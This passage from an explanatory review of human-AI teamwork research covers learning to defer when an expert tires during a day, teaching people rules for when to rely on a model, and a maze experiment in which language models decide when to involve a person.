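Pesenti and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Patrick Hemmer and colleagues in which people given deferred cases felt more capable and more satisfied than people given randomly selected ones.

### Experts who get tired

A person's accuracy also changes over a day, while a standard deferral policy assumes that it stays the same. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. This drop alone does not show that they became worse overall, because they could also have found more cancers. Mou and colleagues also found nine people in the CIFAR-10H data who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy at labelling photographs fell by more than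 ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session.

To fix this, they let the expert's accuracy in the deferral rule change over time. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of a group of X-rays. A radiologist who is right on 85% of them at nine o'clock should receive them, but if she is right on only 75% by noon, the classifier should take over. The system estimates her current accuracy with a *recurrent neural network*, a model that carries information forward from one case to the next. The network receives the image and whether her most recent checked answer was correct.

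It learns this only from the cases it defers. If it stops sending her X-rays after several mistakes, it keeps the last result it received and may be slow to detect that she has recovered after lunch. Checking an answer can also take days in a hospital, so Mou and colleagues tested the method with late, wrong and missing feedback.

The method classified photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech more accurately than ordinary learning to defer. All the experts were simulated, though some followed the accuracy curves of real CIFAR-10H annotators. The simulation could not show how a radiologist would react to a system that withdraws cases when it estimates that she is tired. Having her decide every case together with the AI would not avoid fatigue either, because she would have more to read.

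### Teaching people when to rely on a model

Better training is the natural response to the mistakes that Agarwal and colleagues found. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, tried to teach people where a particular model is reliable. Their method, IntegrAI, works as follows:

1. Record people's answers without the AI, and record when they choose to rely on it.
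2. Find groups of similar cases where people rely on the AI too much or too little.
3. Have a language model, GPT-3.5, describe each group in words, and refine the description with examples that do not fit it.
4. Teach people these rules before they start work.

The main test was to spot traffic lights in noisy photographs taken from a car. A rule might be to ignore the AI on highways at night and use its answer in cities by day. Teaching people such rules, called *onboarding*, raised the team's accuracy by 5.2% compared with no onboarding.

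Onboarding had no effect on multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. One possible reason is that the questions a language model gets wrong may have little visible in common, whereas a person can recognise a highway at night immediately. Without onboarding, showing people a recommendation to use or ignore the AI on each question made them less accurate.

The traffic-light result supports keeping a person involved in every case. But the rules come from comparing the person's error with the AI's, and under each one, the person follows either their own judgement or the AI's advice. IntegrAI leaves combining the two for future work. People in effect learned a deferral policy that they could apply or override. The gain therefore does not show that they had learned to merge two pieces of evidence, which the radiologists had failed to do.

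The selective-disclosure studies described earlier point the same way, since following the model more often would have improved accuracy on the emails.

### Letting a current model choose

Newer models can decide for themselves when to involve a person. *Who Takes the Lead?* tested four language models in October 2026, among them GPT 5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.8 27B. A model and a person each controlled a figure in a small maze and tried to get either figure to a target in as few turns as possible. On each turn, the model could move its own figure, suggest a direction for the person to move, or leave the move entirely to the person.

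Three of the models could solve nearly every maze alone. When their own route was shorter or the routes were equal, these models almost always made the first move themselves. When the person's route was two steps shorter, they handed over the first move in 78% to 83% of games. The fourth model, Command R, solved only 22% of the mazes alone, and whether it involved the person depended little on whose route was shorter. Whenever a model handed over the first move, it also suggested a direction.

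The stronger models therefore divided the work sensibly without any training in deferral. The experiment was small, with 480 games played by four of the paper's authors. The person's only advantage was the figure's position. Because the models could see the whole maze and the person could not, the games do not test whether a model recognises that a person has information the model lacks, such as what a radiologist learns from talking to a patient.
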